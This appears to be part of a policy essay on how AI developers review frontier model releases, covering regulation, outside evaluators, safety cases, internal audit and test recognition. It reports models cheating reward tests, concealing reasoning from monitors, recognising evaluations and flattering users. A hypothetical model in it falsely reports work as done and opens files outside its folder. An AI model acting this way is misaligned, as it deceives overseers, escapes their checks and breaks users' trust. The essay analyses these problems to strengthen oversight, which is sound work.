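Two sets of rules now cover these decisions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both.

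| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a risk | Set criteria for each risk, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Publish how the company sets thresholds and reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
| Responsibility | Assign the oversight, management, monitoring and independent checking of risks | Publish the internal governance that makes staff follow the framework |
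| Reports by staff | Promote a culture in which staff can challenge decisions; the examples include yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy and no retaliation | Large developers must offer safety staff an anonymous channel, monthly updates on each report, and a summary for directors every quarter |

Neither law sets a limit on acceptable risk. Each company sets its own, and regulators can mainly check whether the company explained that limit and kept to it. The rules on responsibility are also easy to satisfy formally. OpenAI's framework makes one of its companies responsible for complying with the Californian law and its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU Code, but it names no person who must follow a particular model's case.

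California's rules on staff reports go further. The company must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and a quarterly summary takes the concern past managers who may have dismissed it. As reported, the exchange gave the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring neither assurance. However, SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people in the company. A designer who finds a new model slightly odd would probably not be protected.

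### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro reports that it linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks for independent assessment of safety controls.

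The commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge because the assessors do not have the same access as employees. That is a fair reading of the published terms, but OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge.

Apollo's part is the best described. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will test four claims:

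- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors often miss such reasoning, a clean record of internal use has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it is almost no evidence either way. METR is studying OpenAI's monitoring separately, so the two groups would benefit a good deal from comparing results before either publishes.

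OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects what readers can judge, but the terms still protect its published conclusions more than readers' ability to check them.

In November, METR finished an 11-week study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, which let outsiders examine one question at length but did not give them a permanent presence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could eventually set common terms for outsiders' access, which each company now negotiates for itself.

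### How good are the written policies?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the twelve published policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 percent, much higher than any of the twelve policies but still short of the older industries' standards.

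Almost all the policies lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a level of capability at which development would pause, and a systematic search for unknown risks. The missing risk limit matters for pooling because even reviewers who combine their findings perfectly need something to compare the total with. Without a limit set in advance, they may choose one that suits the launch.

The scores measure only documents, so the study would not detect careful habits that a company never wrote down, or staff ignoring an excellent policy under pressure. Several policies have also changed since the study. The ranking of companies is therefore less useful than the list of shared gaps.

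### What staff told Axios in November 2026

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their newest models. According to Daily Sabah's summary, the article was based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some thought the problems could be solved, and others wanted training to stop. Their two main technical worries were that models learn to cheat the tests that reward them, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy human monitors.

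An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed an early phase of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit first. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the article names none of these employees and includes no response from executives.

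Many of the two dozen sources who spoke to Axios may have heard about the same few tests, so their accounts cannot be treated as two dozen independent findings. The coverage also does not show whether they had first used their companies' own channels. If they had, the decision-makers may already know everything Axios was told and disagree with it. If they had not, the companies need to find out why.

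Concealed reasoning is the more serious worry for the companies' procedures, because OpenAI's monitors, its 30-minute rule and part of its argument for safe training all depend on models writing down what they intend to do. If the models have begun to tailor their written reasoning to satisfy the monitors, a clean monitoring record would be much weaker evidence at the next release review, regardless of who conducts it.

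## Which of these practices carry over to AI releases?

Drug regulators and space agencies developed their reviews for products that stay largely unchanged during review. An AI developer may train a new version of a model every week, so a finding can be out of date before anyone discusses it. No regulator sees all the evidence, so the company has to judge it itself. Some faults are new, so reviewers have no past cases to compare them with. Harm can also start as soon as employees use a model, well before launch.

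Six practices from other fields still look worth copying, but each needs changes.

### An owner and a register

A case owner addresses the failure in Southport, where no one was required to keep working on the case and every agency had a reason to stop. If a developer appointed a new owner for each weekly version, the history would again be split between people. One person should instead follow a line of related models, including those nobody plans to sell, from the first training run in which they can use tools until the company withdraws the last version. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for research only, so it would have had no owner if the company had assigned owners only to its products.

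An owner can fail because they are overworked or because other teams are free to ignore their questions. Models also run at night and at weekends, so the owner needs a deputy with the same access.

A findings register is a shared record that lists every open finding with its source and owner, and later how it was resolved. It would help when responders know something in June that their leaders still don't know in July. For AI, each entry should name the exact version that showed the behaviour. An open finding should carry over to each new version until someone shows that the behaviour is gone. Otherwise every new version would start with a clean record. Under this rule, Apollo's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 would have stayed open until someone put the final model through the tests that had produced the worst results.

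Staff may leave concerns out of a risk register because a plaintiff could quote the entries, or add so many trivial ones that nobody reads it. With AI releases, the model under review might also read the register, because employees connect models to internal documents. It could then find out which of its habits the reviewers have noticed and how they look for them. The developer should keep the register away from the models it describes and out of the training data for later ones.

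### Written judgements and an integrated review

If reviewers write down their judgements before they meet, the group is less likely to settle on whatever most members already believe. But in the experiments, people who had picked a favourite tended to keep it even after reading all the evidence. Reviewers should therefore circulate their observations but give their recommendations privately to the case owner, so that nobody arrives with a public position to defend.

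Teams that review AI models increasingly use other AI models to search transcripts and draft reports. Five teams that rely on the same assistant may all miss the same problems, and the assistant may be closely related to the model under review. Each judgement should state which tools the team used, and someone on each team should read some of the transcripts directly. Submitting written judgements before the meeting can also become a formality, with every team writing "no concerns" at the last minute.

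An integrated review combines the teams' findings into one argument and shows where the teams disagree, as the FDA tries to do for drugs. A developer that frequently changes its models needs a document it can revise in parts. For example, if employees give a model a new tool, the teams should recheck only the claims that depend on the model's tools.

A safety case could serve this purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them, so nobody has to prove that it is unsafe, as the shuttle engineers were asked to do and could not. In one sketch of a safety case, the developer has to show that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in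 ten million per year. Testing alone could not show this, because it would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. The developer also has to explain why the event is so unlikely, and reviewers can challenge the explanation.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective. Critics say safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. The people who write the argument usually also want the release. A separate team should therefore try to refute the argument, as in Anthropic's pilot, and the final document should include that team's objections beside the claims they concern.

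### An authority outside the product schedule

An AI developer could fairly easily set up an authority like NASA's, with its own reporting line for staff who disagree with a project. Independent judgement would be harder to obtain, because the people who understand a new model best are often those who built it, and many of them own shares in the company. The authority would also need power over training and internal use, since a veto on public release would come too late to prevent some harms.

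Most listed companies use the three lines model to separate similar duties. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should do the same, building on his proposal in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The last column below shows one way to apply the model.

| Line | Role | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Provides the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks | Research and product teams |
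| Second | Advises, monitors and challenges the first line | Safety, security and legal reviewers; case owners |
| Third | Checks whether the first two lines do their work well, and reports to the board | Internal auditors |

Part-time directors depend on what executives tell them. Under this model, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that estimate. Auditors could attend release meetings and interview staff to find out whether people follow the safety policy in substance or only formally. They could also question convenient interpretations of test results and receive reports from whistleblowers.

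Internal audit checks how a company makes decisions but does not make them. Auditors would probably not have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, because they do not watch alerts. An audit that spring might have found that the company had not made clear who could stop a run. Auditors could also examine the internal use of models before release, which was largely outside the scope of external checks, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

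Schuett lists three limits of internal audit: it adds friction, senior management can capture it, and it works only if individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. He also cites studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls. Those findings are encouraging, but auditors have long experience of fraud and almost none of models that deceive their testers.

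### When should a decision be reopened?

A release decision depends on conditions that may later change, so the company should list in advance which changes would require the original decision-makers to review it. For a drug, the main trigger is new evidence of harm. An unchanged AI model can become more dangerous when users find better prompts or connect it to new tools.

In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for a limited amount of further training. If the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new safety case. Other sensible triggers are a new kind of access inside the company, an incident with a related model elsewhere, and the discovery that a test used in the decision was faulty.

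The case owner also has to watch for each trigger. If the triggers are too sensitive, the developer will reopen decisions so often that people stop taking the process seriously. The rule also has limited value if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot take them back, so such a release needs a wider safety margin from the start.

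### A model that recognises tests

All six practices rely on evidence, and a model that can detect when it is being tested can spoil several teams' evidence at once. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models.

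The experiment measured what models can do when asked directly. It did not establish whether they notice a test unprompted or act differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested hardly changed their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns against treating awareness of tests as a single ability. A model may recognise a test and behave as it would elsewhere, or behave worse because it thinks a simulation has no consequences.

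Even so, the possibility limits what clean results can prove. Suppose a share r of faulty models recognise every test and behave like sound models until it ends. Each test catches 80 percent of the other faulty models and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of n clean results is then

r + (1 − r) × (0.2/0.9)ⁿ

Each test shrinks the second term but not the first, so the ratio cannot fall below r. If the chance of a fault is 20 percent before testing, clean results lower it as follows.

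| Clean results | Chance of a fault if no model recognises tests | Chance of a fault if 30% of faulty models do |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| Two | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| Five | 0.01% | 7.0% |

A decision-maker who treated five clean reports as independent would think this model about 500 times safer than it is. A sixth test of the same kind would make almost no difference. The developer needs evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, such as records of real use or measurements of its internal activity. Outsiders often cannot get either, and records of real use exist only after someone has taken the risk of using the model.

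Reviewers can at least stop counting a result as clean when the model may have recognised the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside each result, how easily a model can recognise the test as a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The register should record such a test as inconclusive, because an empty entry could look like a pass.

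### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer plans to release a coding model called Rowan in ten days. Employees have used it for a month. Five teams have each entered one finding in the register.

| Team | Finding | Why it would not block the release alone |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluators | Rowan's score on a coding test rose from 70 to 84 percent in one version | Everyone wanted a higher score |
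| Alignment researchers | In 3 of 200 transcripts from that test, Rowan's reasoning discusses how the automatic checker works | It is rare and breaks no rule |
| Security testers | In 2 of 40 runs, Rowan opened files outside its assigned folder | The files contained nothing sensitive |
| Product team | Some trial users say Rowan called work finished when it was not | Complaints are only slightly more common than before |
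| Outside testers | An early snapshot answered a dangerous chemistry question in Welsh | Later training may have fixed it |

The case owner looks for a single fault that would explain several of these findings. Four of them fit a model that had learnt to satisfy the checker instead of doing the job. Such a model might score higher, think about the checker and search for its files, and describe unfinished work as finished. She then asks where each finding came from and learns that the alignment researchers took their transcripts from the capability evaluators' test runs, which means the four findings rest on three sources. The chemistry answer probably has a different cause, so she asks the outside testers to repeat their test on the current version.

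She has time for one substantial test of the suspected fault, and it should give clearly different results depending on whether the fault exists. She asks engineers to recheck 200 jobs that employees have already given Rowan, using checks it has never seen, because Rowan might recognise the coding test if she ran it again. The teams agree beforehand to treat the result as a serious fault if Rowan falsely reported success in at least 10 percent of jobs, and to drop the explanation if the rate is 5 percent or less. If the rate is in between, they will check another 200 jobs.

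The engineers find 26 false reports in 200, or 13 percent. The previous version made 8 in a similar set of the same size. If the two versions were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand comparisons. The current version refuses the chemistry question in all 300 attempts, and a second reviewer agrees to close that finding.

The owner puts three options to the executive who holds the decision right.

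| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | Customers get a more capable model on time | Rowan may misreport about one job in eight |
| Restrict Rowan to suggestions that a person must accept | Customers get much of the benefit and can check each change | People may accept suggestions without reading them |
| Delay for a month and retrain | The developer can remove the reward for pleasing the checker | Retraining may introduce another fault |

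The owner recommends restriction. A security tester wants a delay instead, because customers could write software that automatically accepts every suggestion. The owner attaches her dissent to the recommendation in her own words, and the executive has to answer it in writing. He might choose restriction but release Rowan only in the company's own app, where customers can't automate the approval. He should also apply the restriction to employees at once, since they have been giving Rowan whole jobs for a month. He would review the decision before anyone lifted the restriction, or if a monthly check found no improvement.

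This example is tidier than a real case. An imaginative owner could find an explanation that links almost any four odd findings, so the teams had to agree in advance what result would count against hers. If the engineers had found only eight false reports, the four findings would have gone back to their teams as separate questions.

### Redundancy or learning from use?

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies are far too careless. He had overseen the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow planning that an ordinary human mistake can't cause a disaster,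 as Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports.

Robinson objects mainly to iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and improves its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that this approach effectively guarantees failures, and that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that developers should rely more on safety experts from other fields and that, before building much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is looking.

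OpenAI defended its approach before his essay appeared. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that learns from iterative deployment as well as from theory. The company believes AI improves gradually, so it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. In a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI suggests that treating AI's arrival as one sudden event leads to too much caution about today's systems, and gives its handling of GPT-2 as an example. It replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

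The GPT-4o update partly supports OpenAI's case for learning from use, because users exposed the model's flattery within days and staff could undo the update. But when the company learnt from the Hugging Face breach, somebody else bore the harm. Learning from use is reasonable if a fault shows itself quickly, does limited harm and can be undone. Robinson's argument is strongest for faults that don't meet all three conditions, especially in models that can act by themselves.

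His comparison also has a weakness, because engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails and design backups to fail independently. Several AI safeguards may fail together if they all rely on the model's written reasoning and the model conceals its intentions there. OpenAI also claims to use redundancy for safety, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether its safeguards are independent and whether it should wait until they are.

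*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes a position between them. It accepts that developers will put more effort into safety as unsafe agents become less useful to customers, but warns that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology advances. A company might learn the right lesson from a failure but release two more models before it changes its procedures.

### Would more signatures help?

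The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* should give more people the power to stop a release. He objected that it treated decisions to proceed and to halt alike. In his view, a risky release, or further training past a checkpoint, should need approval from all four groups involved in the decision, and each group should be able to halt work immediately in an emergency. Under his proposal, people could still disagree without vetoing, and the leadership would make ordinary decisions.

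He thought such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch. It probably would have, but only if the engineers had held the veto instead of their managers. Extra vetoes also block more sound models when reviewers make independent mistakes. If all four groups read the same file and trust the same tests, their vetoes block fewer sound models but add little protection against a model that recognised those tests.

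Another objection is that more process makes everyone less responsible. A fourth person who signs may assume that the first three looked carefully, much as GM's committees passed the ignition-switch problem to one another. Schuett also warns that directors who receive separate reports from several groups can suffer "assurance fatigue" and may still miss the gaps between the reports. Each person who signs should therefore answer one specific question. For example, a security lead would sign that the sandbox is adequate for this model, not that Rowan is "safe".

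Approval requirements can also delay repairs. OpenAI's staff changed GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night, and the flattery would have lasted longer if they had needed four approvals. AI developers should apply Mowshowitz's distinction between proceeding and halting by letting one authorised person restrict a model or restore an older version at once, but requiring a full review before they release the model again. A repair that retrains the model should count as a new release, because it can introduce new faults.

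### What remains unspecified

A company could adopt all six practices and still not know how much risk to accept. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but AI developers set their own limits. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers treat a dangerous capability as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards and continue. Two companies with the same findings could therefore follow their own policies and make opposite decisions.

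There is also no agreed way to combine different kinds of risk. Some industries let a company accept one risk if it reduces other risks by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out an AI model, and how to compare physical harm with damage to people's rights. They also question whether safety cases suit AI, because the method came from mature technologies and is less useful when risks are numerous and poorly understood.

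The rules are least clear for use inside the company. The researchers suggest borrowing a rule from nuclear research and from laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, where staff need permission to work even with something that will never be sold. Under that rule, the developer in the example would have had to decide, a month before anyone discussed releasing Rowan, whether employees could give it their files.
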